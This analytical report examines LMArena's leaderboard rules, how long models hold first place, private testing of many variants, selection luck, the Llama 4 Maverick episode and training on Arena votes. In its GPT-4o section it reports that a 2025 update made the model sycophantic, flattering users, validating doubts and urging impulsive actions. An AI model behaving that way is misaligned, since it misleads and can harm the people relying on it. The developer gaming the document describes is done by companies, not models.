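When LMArena reintroduced its site in 2025, it explained the rule by saying that people should be able to use a ranked model and check the result for themselves. The o3 and Llama 4 episodes support this reasoning. In each case, the tested model differed from the released one, and outsiders could measure the difference only once they had the released model.

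But the same rule requires a developer to release a model to get a rank. A developer that holds back a finished model for another month of safety tests goes unranked, just like one that has no finished model. If the rank is worth money, the rule gives the first developer a reason to stop testing and release.

How much Arena's listing rule pressures a developer to release a model depends partly on what else the developer can announce. A company that wants to prove it has a leading model can publish SWE-bench results or give Artificial Analysis early access without a public release. An Arena rank does require one, so the rule's effect is limited by how much more the company values that rank than the other results.

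The rule also affects release timing only for models that a developer is willing to put into battles but isn't yet ready to release. Even without the rule, Arena couldn't score a model that its developer wasn't willing to show to strangers. The models it does affect may still need important work, because a model can be safe enough for battles but not for an API. Arena's visitors can't seek out a code-named model, while someone with an API key can send a model thousands of requests and keep adjusting them until one gets past its safeguards.

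Arena could instead rank unreleased models and label them as such, as Artificial Analysis does. Developers would then no longer have to release a model to get a rank, but they could advertise positions that nobody could check, which Arena has reason to avoid after Llama 4. The early-release route is a compromise, though its two-week limit does little to help a developer that needs two more months.

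The policy also gives a developer that expects a poor rank more reason to delay its release. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model from testing at any time, but Arena won't pause or stop testing a public model once it has started, and it publishes the score at the end.

### Previews and experimental versions

Many developers first release a model as a "preview" or "experimental" version. The label means the model may change or be withdrawn, and it usually comes with fewer promises about reliability. Arena's rule is about access, so a preview that anyone can use qualifies.

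Arena's changelog lists many preview and experimental models. Between November 2025 and early January 2026, Arena listed five dated previews of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 on its text or vision boards, then added a version without the preview label on 14 January. From October 2025 to March 2026, it listed five versions of Amazon's "nova-experimental-chat". It added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to three boards as a preview in February 2026, and Artificial Analysis still called the model "Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview" at the end of September.

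LMArena said in 2025 that it ranks only models with "longer-term support", but its written minimum is 30 days, which a preview can easily meet. According to TestingCatalog, Google usually releases a preview first, then a better version for general availability. A developer that works this way can have a rank while it is still improving the model.

The preview label makes a rank easier to get, but mostly by letting the developer put off commercial work, such as guarantees of reliability and long-term support. It doesn't limit who uses the model or what they use it for. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a public preview as easily as a finished product, so the developer needs to finish its checks against misuse before releasing the preview.

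## What first place is worth and how long it lasts

A model that reaches first place on Arena stays there for about 35 days on average. Smith, writing on the AI news site Aigazine, takes this figure from Arena's own analysis of every leading model since mid-2023. Most former leaders dropped out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten within about seven. By the time Smith wrote, OpenAI's o1 had fallen to 56th and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

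Smith doesn't explain how Arena counted, and the method could change the average a great deal, because models with nearly equal scores used to share a rank. In October 2025, LMArena ranked four models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI joint first, including a GPT-4.5 preview released in February. GPT-4.5 was still a leader after more than seven months if shared places count, but if only the highest score counts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led alone by five points. Arena no longer lets models share first place, which makes it scarcer.

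### Six leaders in a year

The table lists the models that led Arena's text board between November 2025 and November 2026. The dates come from Arena's changelog and from dated reports and copies of the board. A range means these sources disagree or leave a gap.

| Model | Developer | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 79–85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5–11 February 2026 | 119–171 |
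| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 10 June–26 July | 61–109 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 25–27 September | 4–5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September | 29–46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 29 October–15 November | 14–31 by 29 November |

The first two rows rest partly on inference. When Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* copied the board on 11 February, Gemini 3 Pro was behind only the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, so it had probably led since Arena listed it in November. In IT之家's list for the week ending 2 August, only Fable 5 had a higher score than Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 then probably led until Fable 5 arrived. 杨 gives the dates of the autumn changes, and IT之家 still ranked Carbon first in the last week of November.

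Six models led over 376 days, for an average of about 63 days each, nearly twice the average that Smith reports. The table may omit models that led for only a few days between two dated copies, but it would have to omit five to bring the average below 35 days. Smith expected even shorter stays in 2026, but they were much longer until late September, after which three new leaders arrived within about seven weeks.

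An average is also a poor guide to what a particular developer can expect. Opus 5.5 led for less than a week, while Opus 4.6 led for at least four months.

First place changed developers only twice that year, from Google to Anthropic in February and back to Google at the end of September. Anthropic probably led for more than seven months without a break. At the start of August, Meta's Muse Spark, the best text model any other developer had released that spring, was 17 points behind Opus 4.6. When Carbon replaced Argon, Google kept first place, but an average calculated per model counts that as the end of a lead. Such an average therefore makes first place look harder for a company to keep than it is.

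### Other leaderboards, and places below first

Counts based on benchmarks give similar figures. On Epoch AI's composite index, GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by o1, lasted 98 days. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, puts the average lead of a frontier model at 41 days.

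Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and acknowledges that a stricter rule would lengthen several leads. It also uses current estimates to identify past leaders, so its leader for a given month may not be the model people thought was best at the time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that improvements from one leader to the next now come faster but are smaller than in the days of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

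Leaderboards can have different leaders, so OpenAI and Anthropic could both truthfully advertise a first place in the summer of 2026. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch's index with 161.3 points, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 161.0. On Arena's text board, Fable 5 was first by late July, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten at the start of August.

A model can keep a high rank much longer than it keeps first place. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) still listed Claude Opus 4.6 in joint third in mid-October, eight months after its release. By late November, newer models had pushed it down to eighth, though its score had fallen by only one point. Three of the top ten models on the text board at the start of August were still in the top ten 16 weeks later.

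Over the same 16 weeks, all ten models that led the web development board in early August fell out of its top ten, according to IT之家's list for 16–22 November. Moonshot's Kimi K3 went from 2nd to 22nd while its score fell by 17 points. The leading score rose by 119 points, compared with 18 on the text board. To stay near the top, a developer that sells mainly to programmers therefore has to release new models more often than one that cares about general chat.

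### Press coverage

Press coverage is the easiest reward to observe, and much of it goes to new models whether or not they come first. Three headlines are a small test of this. The headline of IT之家's weekly report on 3 August was about Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max entering the overall top five. On 7 September, it led with several Chinese models joining the web development board and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 reaching the top three for video. On 19 October, 杨's headline for DoNews was about Kimi K3 entering the top ten for coding. In all three weeks, the overall leader kept its place and didn't make the headline.

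A new leader made the headline only on 16 November, when Carbon took first place. The next two headlines were about versions of Gemini 4 Neon that had joined the board in third place. The second version was the same model set to reason for longer, and it scored 1512, one point less than the first had a week earlier.

Six headlines aren't many, and two Chinese outlets will naturally take an interest in Chinese models. But the pattern is what one would expect of news generally, since outlets report when a model takes first place and have little reason to report that it is still there. A developer that wants more coverage needs to release another model, or at least a new version of the old one.

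### Investors and employees

Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. That is plausible, since an investor who can't test models may want a simple sign of who is ahead. But Willison gives no example of an investment that depended on a rank, and investors also see sales figures, which are a better guide to a company's prospects.

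Share prices could in principle provide better evidence. An event study compares how a share moves just after some news with how it would be expected to move given the wider market. But Arena often lists a model on its release date, so any jump in Google's share price that day would reflect the model itself, its price and its benchmark results as well as its rank. Models that get their text rank a week or more after release would make a better test, although investors would already know a lot about them by then.

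Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so even a valuable first place might have too small an effect on their share prices to notice.

The effect on recruits and staff morale is harder to determine. Researchers may well prefer to join the top-ranked company, and a public rank gives employees something to celebrate. OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025 suggests that managers care about rivals' launches. But researchers also choose employers for pay, computing power and colleagues, and they can judge a rival's model by using it. I expect a rank to influence them less than it influences customers who have never compared two models.

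### Prediction markets

First place is worth money to traders on Polymarket, a prediction site where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The market *Which company has best AI model end of June?* paid out on the company whose model ranked first on Arena's text board at noon, New York time, on 30 June 2026. If two models shared a rank, the one with the higher Arena score would win, using unrounded scores if the published ones matched. If they were still tied, the company whose name came first alphabetically would win.

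Before the market on first place closed, 7,380 traders had made about 127,000 trades in it, worth $5 million. A matching market on second place had drawn 715 traders and $352,000, according to Polymarket. First place attracted about 14 times as much trading as second. Part of that gap probably exists because most people would rather bet on who wins any race than on who comes second. Still, of all the rewards, this one depends most on being first, because a contract on a model pays nothing if that model finishes even one point behind the leader.

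Under the rules, the outcome can also depend on details that have little to do with quality. The $5 million market used scores without style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting. Polymarket ran a parallel market with the correction on, which drew $1 million, and the two could have had different winners. In an earlier market, where traders had exchanged $514,000 over whether Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, would lead in November 2025, the first tiebreaker was alphabetical order, so a tie between Google and xAI would have gone to Google.

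These trading volumes overstate the money at risk, because the same dollar counts again each time someone trades it. More importantly, none of the money goes to the developer. A market may bring the leader some extra publicity, but $5 million of trading is no reason for Google to move a launch.

Individual employees could have a motive that their company doesn't. They may know a model's private test score and planned release date, and could profit by trading on either. Someone holding June contracts could make much more from a launch on 29 June than from one on 1 July. But few employees can change a launch date, and trading averaged less than $700 per person, so this is a better reason to worry about insider trading than about rushed releases. Traders might also try to influence the voting, since a few dozen votes can separate the top two models, though battles hide the models' names, which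 makes this harder.

### Customers

Customers matter most, because their spending could reward a developer for releasing early. Data on which models they use come largely from OpenRouter, which lets software companies switch between many developers' models through one API.

Willison pointed out that in April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena but first on OpenRouter by monthly use, with 1.21 trillion tokens processed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed with 1.04 trillion and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had 503 billion. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who suggested ranking models by OpenRouter's figures. Karpathy argued that OpenRouter's customers have real work to do, run their own private tests and lose out if they choose badly. Willison's main reservation was that one very large customer could change the order by switching models.

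Tunguz (2026) reported in August that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that weren't state of the art. Six cheaper models carried most of the traffic, with about 77% of the performance of the best models at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5, which was then first on Arena.

But the state-of-the-art models' share of spending could be much larger than their 16% share of tokens. Suppose each of them cost as much as Fable 5 and every other model cost 2.5% as much. Out of every 100 tokens, the 84 from other models would together cost as much as 2.1 tokens from Fable 5, so the state-of-the-art models would account for 16/18.1 of the spending, or 88%. If they cost half as much as Fable 5 on average and other models' prices stayed the same, they would still account for 79%. Real prices vary more than this, but Tunguz's figures are compatible with most of the money going to the best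 models. They don't show that it goes to the model in first place, since several models count as state of the art at any time.

Customers also move on quickly. Citing a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Tunguz reports that AI models keep between just under 10% and about 40% of a group of new customers after five months, compared with the roughly 90% he assumes for ordinary business software. He concludes that startups build on whichever model is winning this month and switch the next. If so, being first brings in customers for only a short time. But even the group with the lowest retention still has some customers after five months, when the typical leader has long since lost its place, so a brief lead can have a lasting benefit.

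None of this shows that rank causes use. In July 2026, OpenAI published a chart showing a surge of users for its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena didn't add Sol to the text board until 31 July, and Sol wasn't in the top ten that week. Sol was on the web development board from 10 July and ranked sixth there at the start of August. Many people evidently adopted it even though it wasn't first on either board, perhaps because OpenAI offered it to its existing users.

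The narrow leads on Arena would allow a better test of whether first place itself attracts users. When two models are a few points apart, chance largely decides which is first. If the leader regularly gained many more users than the runner-up, the rank itself would be the likely cause. Carbon and Argon come from the same developer, have the same list price and were seven points apart in late November, but Carbon was newer, and customers may try a model simply because it is new. Researchers would need many such pairs, and the text board had only six leaders in a year.

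### Where rank and sales part

In late 2025, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI both on Arena and among corporate clients, although Google led Arena. In Cherry AI's February 2026 copy of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of 2025, was 15 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and no OpenAI model was in the top eight. Arena rank was a poor guide to business preference mainly for Google and xAI. Grok 4.1, from xAI, was slightly ahead of Opus 4.5, even though businesses preferred Anthropic.

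In the week of 16–22 November 2026, OpenAI had no model in the top ten of Arena's text leaderboard, while Anthropic had six, Google three and Meta one. Yet ChatGPT remained one of the most widely used chatbots in the world. Many of its users have never seen Arena, and a rival's ten-point lead won't easily draw them away from their saved conversations, subscriptions and habits.

Businesses may also be looking at other boards. That week, OpenAI held four of the top ten places on the web development board, the highest being fifth, and its GPT-6.2 Astra ranked seventh on the agent board. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh on the text board but first on the other two. A company that wants a model to write software has good reason to care more about the web development and agent boards than about which model strangers prefer for a short chat.

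Meta has given a similar reason for not optimizing its models for Arena. In remarks quoted by Willison, a company representative says that such rankings often reflect things ordinary people don't do with Meta's products, that many are easy to game, and that Meta instead tries to follow what its users say they want and what they do. Meta had an obvious interest in playing down Arena after the Llama 4 episode, but the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the representative also mentions, supports the point.

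In November, Carbon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of Fable 5. Arena's text ranking does not factor in price, which customers also consider. If Carbon won business from Anthropic that month, its lower price may have mattered more than the 23-point gap between the two models.

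## Private testing, choosing the best variant and training on votes

A developer can test an unreleased model on Arena under a code name and see how it scores before deciding whether to launch it. Arena puts the model into battles until it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable score, then shares the score and the conversations with the developer and takes the model off the site. Developers can test several variants of a model this way, as Arena's capacity allows. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only, so up to 80% can include a model that isn't public yet.

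LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests and some 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*. It argues that these tests let its users try the newest models and influence how they turn out. But LMArena publishes a score only if the developer releases the model, so a developer that tests 20 variants and releases one has also chosen which of the 20 scores is published.

### Twenty-seven variants in a month

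The most detailed study of this practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each code-named model who had made it, and attributed it to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

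"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 variants to Meta, all tested in March, shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on the board for questions with images, for a total of 43. Reka, a startup, had one, and academic groups had none. These counts are approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong and because three months of data will miss developers with no upcoming launch. Arena disputed many of the paper's claims in a detailed reply, but not the figure of 27.

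Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. Cohere had a commercial reason to find that Arena favours larger rivals, and Arena, which had just become a company selling neutral evaluation, had a reason to deny it. Calculations that outsiders can repeat therefore deserve more weight than either side's claims about the other.

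Singh and colleagues say that Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few preferred developers test many variants. Arena replies that it published its policy on private tests in March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many variants as it has capacity for. It says that large developers submit more because they make more models, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

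That answers the charge of favouritism well, but the charge of secrecy less well. In the policy it published in 2024, LMSYS told developers they could test unreleased models anonymously. Arena first promised in its reply to state explicitly that all developers could test multiple variants. A small developer reading the 2024 policy might not have guessed that a rival would enter 27 variants.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the data goes to open models, mainly because they differ on whether a model with downloadable weights counts as open source. According to Singh and colleagues, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that open models received 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total for the paper's two open categories.

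Some models also appear in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, so the developers already in the lead collect the most data.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good. Each score is the true strength plus a random error, because each variant meets different users and opponents. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s points, the highest of the N scores will exceed the truth by about:

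- 0.56s for 2 variants
- 1.54s for 10 variants
- 2.0s for 27 variants
- 2.25s for 50 variants

The gain grows slowly with more variants, and s shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Arena makes the same two points in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and concludes that the effect is tiny because each model gets at least 3,000 votes and nobody tests more than 50 variants. Arena simulated that extreme case, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points.

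An error of about 5 points reproduces this result, since 2.25 × 5 is about 11. Arena's published margins suggest a slightly larger error. In IT之家's November 2026 table, Gemini 4 Carbon, which had replaced Gemini 4 Argon in first place, had a margin of ±10 after 4,262 votes. That implies an s of about 5 at that count and about 6 at 3,000 votes. Testing 50 variants would then add about 14 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reached a similar figure by resampling 4,676 Arena battles. With about 163 votes per model, picking the best of 27 added 45 points. Messing projects that the gain would fall to 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch.

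The table shows the expected gain from luck alone, assuming that s is 5 points at 3,000 votes.

| Equally good variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 19 | 11 | 6 |

Arena is right that these numbers are small compared with the gap between a leading model and an average one. But they are large compared with the gap between first and second place, which was 7 points in late November 2026. Suppose a rival's model is truly 7 points better and has so many votes that its score is almost exact. A developer that tests one variant, with an s of 5, has about an 8% chance of scoring higher than the rival. With three equally good variants, the chance that at least one scores higher is 22%, and with 27 it is 90%.

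Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice under different code names, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error, about ±20 points, overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. But the experiment was meant to show that luck alone can produce such a gap, and a developer that may publish the higher score gains from the gap whether or not it reflects a real difference.

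The paper's simulations gave much larger gains, and Arena objected to these most strongly. The May 2025 version reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena said the curve came from random numbers drawn with an arbitrary spread, so its height reflected the authors' choice of spread rather than anything about Arena. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from ten requires a spread of about 65. Sampling error after 3,000 votes is much smaller than that, so the simulated gains are realistic only if the variants differ considerably in true strength.

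Luck also inflates records on headline benchmarks, even without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the software test. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly redrew the tasks and ranked the entries again, and estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

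This comparison is rough, since the record that each new leader broke was inflated too. But the researchers checked their correction on 14 benchmarks by using half the tasks to pick a winner and the other half to score it again. The error in the winner's score averaged 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. If a developer also tried several variants or prompts in-house and published only the best result, luck would inflate its score further, by an amount outsiders couldn't estimate because only the developer knows how many it tried.

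### Fresh votes and the preliminary label

Arena's main defence is that the luck doesn't last. After release, new users vote on the model, and their votes have no reason to repeat the earlier error. If a model enters the leaderboard with m votes and an excess of e points, then after k fresh votes the expected excess is roughly:

e × m / (m + k)

The excess is largest on launch day and gradually disappears as new votes come in. If a model is released with 3,000 votes and an excess of 10 points, the excess falls to 6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 5 after 3,000. Gemini 4 Argon collected about 510 votes a day in autumn 2026. At that rate, the excess would halve in six days and fall to one point in about 53.

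In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. On 18 September 2025, it introduced a broader label, "preliminary", for the score of any model tested anonymously before release, even if the developer tested only one variant. The label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but the policy gives no number.

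Careful readers can see from the label that a score may move, but not how many variants the developer tested, so a score from a single test looks the same as the best of 50. The model also keeps its numbered rank, and headline writers can leave out the label. Arena could remove the luck completely by counting only votes cast after release, but models would then have no score on launch day. Arena counted votes this way for Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic restored access in July 2026.

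### Differences that fresh votes don't remove

A developer near the end of its work often has several variants, trained on different mixtures of examples or tuned for different styles, and voters may actually prefer one of them. *Feedback on Figure 7* faults Singh and colleagues for confusing such a preference with sampling error. Arena argues that a test serves its purpose if it helps a developer find its best model.

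The gain from choosing the best variant is part real strength and part luck. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of t points and the errors have one of s, the best of N scores will exceed the average variant's strength by √(t² + s²) times the same multiple as before. The real share of that gain is t² / (t² + s²). With 27 variants, a t of 10 and an s of 5, the gain is about 22 points, of which about 18 are real and the other 4 or 5 are luck that fades as new votes come in. When the variants differ more in strength, a developer gains more from testing them and loses less of that gain to new votes.

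So the size of the advantage depends mainly on t, which only Arena and the developers have the data to measure. Singh and colleagues tested two variants of a 32-billion-parameter Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Given the scores' margins of error, two identical models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so some of the gap was probably real. But one pair of models is too little to estimate t for Google or Meta.

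Small changes can matter more to voters than Arena scores suggest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters decide on those. A developer that tests a new variant against its own released model can therefore get a clearer result than their scores would predict. However, when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this effect, the leaderboard order hardly changed.

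A real and lasting gain on Arena can come from better reasoning, which is an improvement, or from more headings and compliments. In the second case, the developer's customers may like the winning variant less than the one that lost.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 in early April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced by Willison, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this score put Maverick in second place, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o.

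Testers soon noticed that the Maverick on Arena wasn't the one Meta had released for download. Meta had labelled the Arena version as optimized for conversation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that this version fell from second to fifth place when readers turned on style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting.

On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers. Arena said in the statement quoted by Willison that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". By 11 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

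Luck probably explains little of this 30-place fall. Choosing the best of 27 equally good variants adds about 10 points, and in the Cohere experiment a 38-point gap covered only nine places. Style control accounts for three places. Most of the remaining difference must come from how Meta tuned the experimental version, in ways that Arena's measures of length and formatting didn't capture. The NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names the developer that tested 27 variants before making one public in second place. It isn't publicly known whether the version that scored 1417 was the best of Meta's 27.

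The Meta case is poor evidence that leaderboards rush releases, though it is often cited as proof. Meta earned its rank with a separate version, so the released model didn't have to be good enough to earn it. If anything, this removed a reason to change the launch date, since Meta could tune one model for voters while it prepared another for customers. Arena now requires the tested and released versions to match when a developer wants a rank before release, so a developer that wants a high rank has to tune the model it releases.

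### Training on Arena conversations

Developers can also use what they learn from Arena to train their models. When a developer runs a model through its own API, it sees every prompt that Arena's users send to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, developers whose models run on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from their battles. Developers can collect more prompts by testing more variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of Arena's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

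Old Arena questions are useful to developers because users ask some of them again. In a sample of about 197,000 conversations, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Arena's questions are fresher than those of a fixed test, but a developer who has earlier questions has already seen some of the ones that will come up later.

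To estimate what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. All three trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step and differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena. A version of GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size.

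| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena without making it better in general.

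Arena objected that the experiment never measured performance on Arena. It used ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions judged by an AI instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained on the kind of question in the test. A win rate of 23.5% corresponds to a deficit of about 205 Arena points. If the result carried over fully, training on Arena data would have raised this model's score by about 200 points, but nobody has shown a gain close to that with human voters.

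The MMLU result is also weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. Training on conversations teaches a model to converse, and there is little reason to expect it to improve answers to multiple-choice questions. A fairer comparison would test the three copies with a company's own customers, who also ask open-ended questions but not through Arena. The experiment does make it likely that Arena data helps with Arena-like questions, and that getting this benefit takes little effort, since the researchers trained only three models and did not tune the method.

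Arena said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if tests and data help developers optimize for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". That depends on whether people's votes match what is good for them.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

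OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

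The update then did well in automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their suspicion. It gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

The release took place over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

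None of this feedback came from Arena, and neither account mentions a leaderboard. Willison noted that an earlier GPT-4o update that spring reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5, but that was not the version OpenAI withdrew. So there is no evidence that OpenAI made the model sycophantic to climb the rankings.

The episode is relevant to Arena because OpenAI's user trials include side-by-side comparisons, much like Arena's battles. If ChatGPT's users could approve of a model that flattered them, Arena's voters could too. The voters also have less chance to notice the flattery, because they mostly judge very short conversations, while someone who uses ChatGPT every day may eventually tire of praise.

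It also shows how good preference scores can settle an argument about when to launch. Testers had a vague worry and, at least implicitly, wanted more time, but the scores supported launching. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when user trials look good. A high private score on Arena could likewise outweigh a tester's unease in a launch meeting, because the score is more precise.

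### What private tests do to release dates

Private testing lets a developer see where a model would rank before releasing it. If the developer's best variant scores 6 points above the public leader, it can take first place by launching now, while waiting would give rivals time to move ahead. If the variant scores 6 points below the leader, the developer has a reason to delay the launch and improve the model. Without a private test, the developer would have to guess where the model would rank, and would have less reason to time its launch around the leaderboard.

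Developers that test many variants also tend to overestimate their lead. If a company picks the best of 27 equally good variants and sees a 6-point lead over a well-measured rival, it should expect to be about 4 points behind once enough new votes come in. It can still announce first place at launch, because Arena counts the earlier votes. So a developer could cut its preparations short for a lead that lasts only a week or two.

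Retuning a finished model is much quicker than training a new one. Basic training can take months, but the later stage that shapes a model's style and behaviour can be repeated on the same base. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new training at this later stage. Meta had 27 variants ready in one month. A developer that loses first place by a few points can therefore hope to regain it without waiting for its next big model.

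In November 2024, first place changed hands three times in eight days, going to an experimental version of Google's Gemini on the 14th, a new version of GPT-4o on the 20th and another experimental Gemini on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have developed and tested a new model in a day, so it must have been testing several variants at once. They are very likely right. It is less clear whether Google released the second Gemini early in response to OpenAI or had already planned to release a new version that week. Experimental versions need less preparation than a full product.

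Testing also takes time. At Argon's rate, a variant takes about six days to collect 3,000 votes. Testing 27 variants one after another would take more than five months, so a developer with that many has to test them in parallel. Even then, three rounds of testing and retuning would add nearly three weeks for voting alone. This delays a launch only if the model is otherwise ready, so a developer loses no time if it runs the tests while its safety team is still working.

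Private testing may even reduce the number of releases. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied developers that must make public every model they submit. They proved that submitting copies of a model can still benefit the developer if the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, because each copy collects its own votes and so has another chance to get lucky. They call this the lottery ticket effect. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially with one or a few copies.

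Extra copies also change which opponents a model faces. Hays and colleagues proved that this has little effect if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters correctly, but the effect may be larger with real votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of whichever model helped most usually raised the target model by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to 4th.

A developer that can't test privately can therefore improve its odds by separately releasing more near-identical versions of a model, while one that can gets the same extra chances without releasing anything until it has chosen the best one. If Arena banned private tests and changed nothing else, some developers would probably take longer over each model because they could no longer preview the result, while others would release more versions to find out which one voters like.

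## Why a public ranking can make rivals release sooner

A developer that has a finished model and a private score for it can launch immediately or keep working on it. If the developer cares about its Arena rank, one drawback of waiting is that it loses time in first place.

### What a day of waiting costs

Suppose the best rival score rises by f points a day. A developer's unreleased model is L points ahead of that score today and improves by r points a day until release, when its score stops rising. If the developer waits d days, its model enters L + rd points above today's best rival score. Rivals take (L + rd)/f days from today to catch up, and the developer has already used d of them, so its time in first place is:

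L/f + (r/f − 1)d

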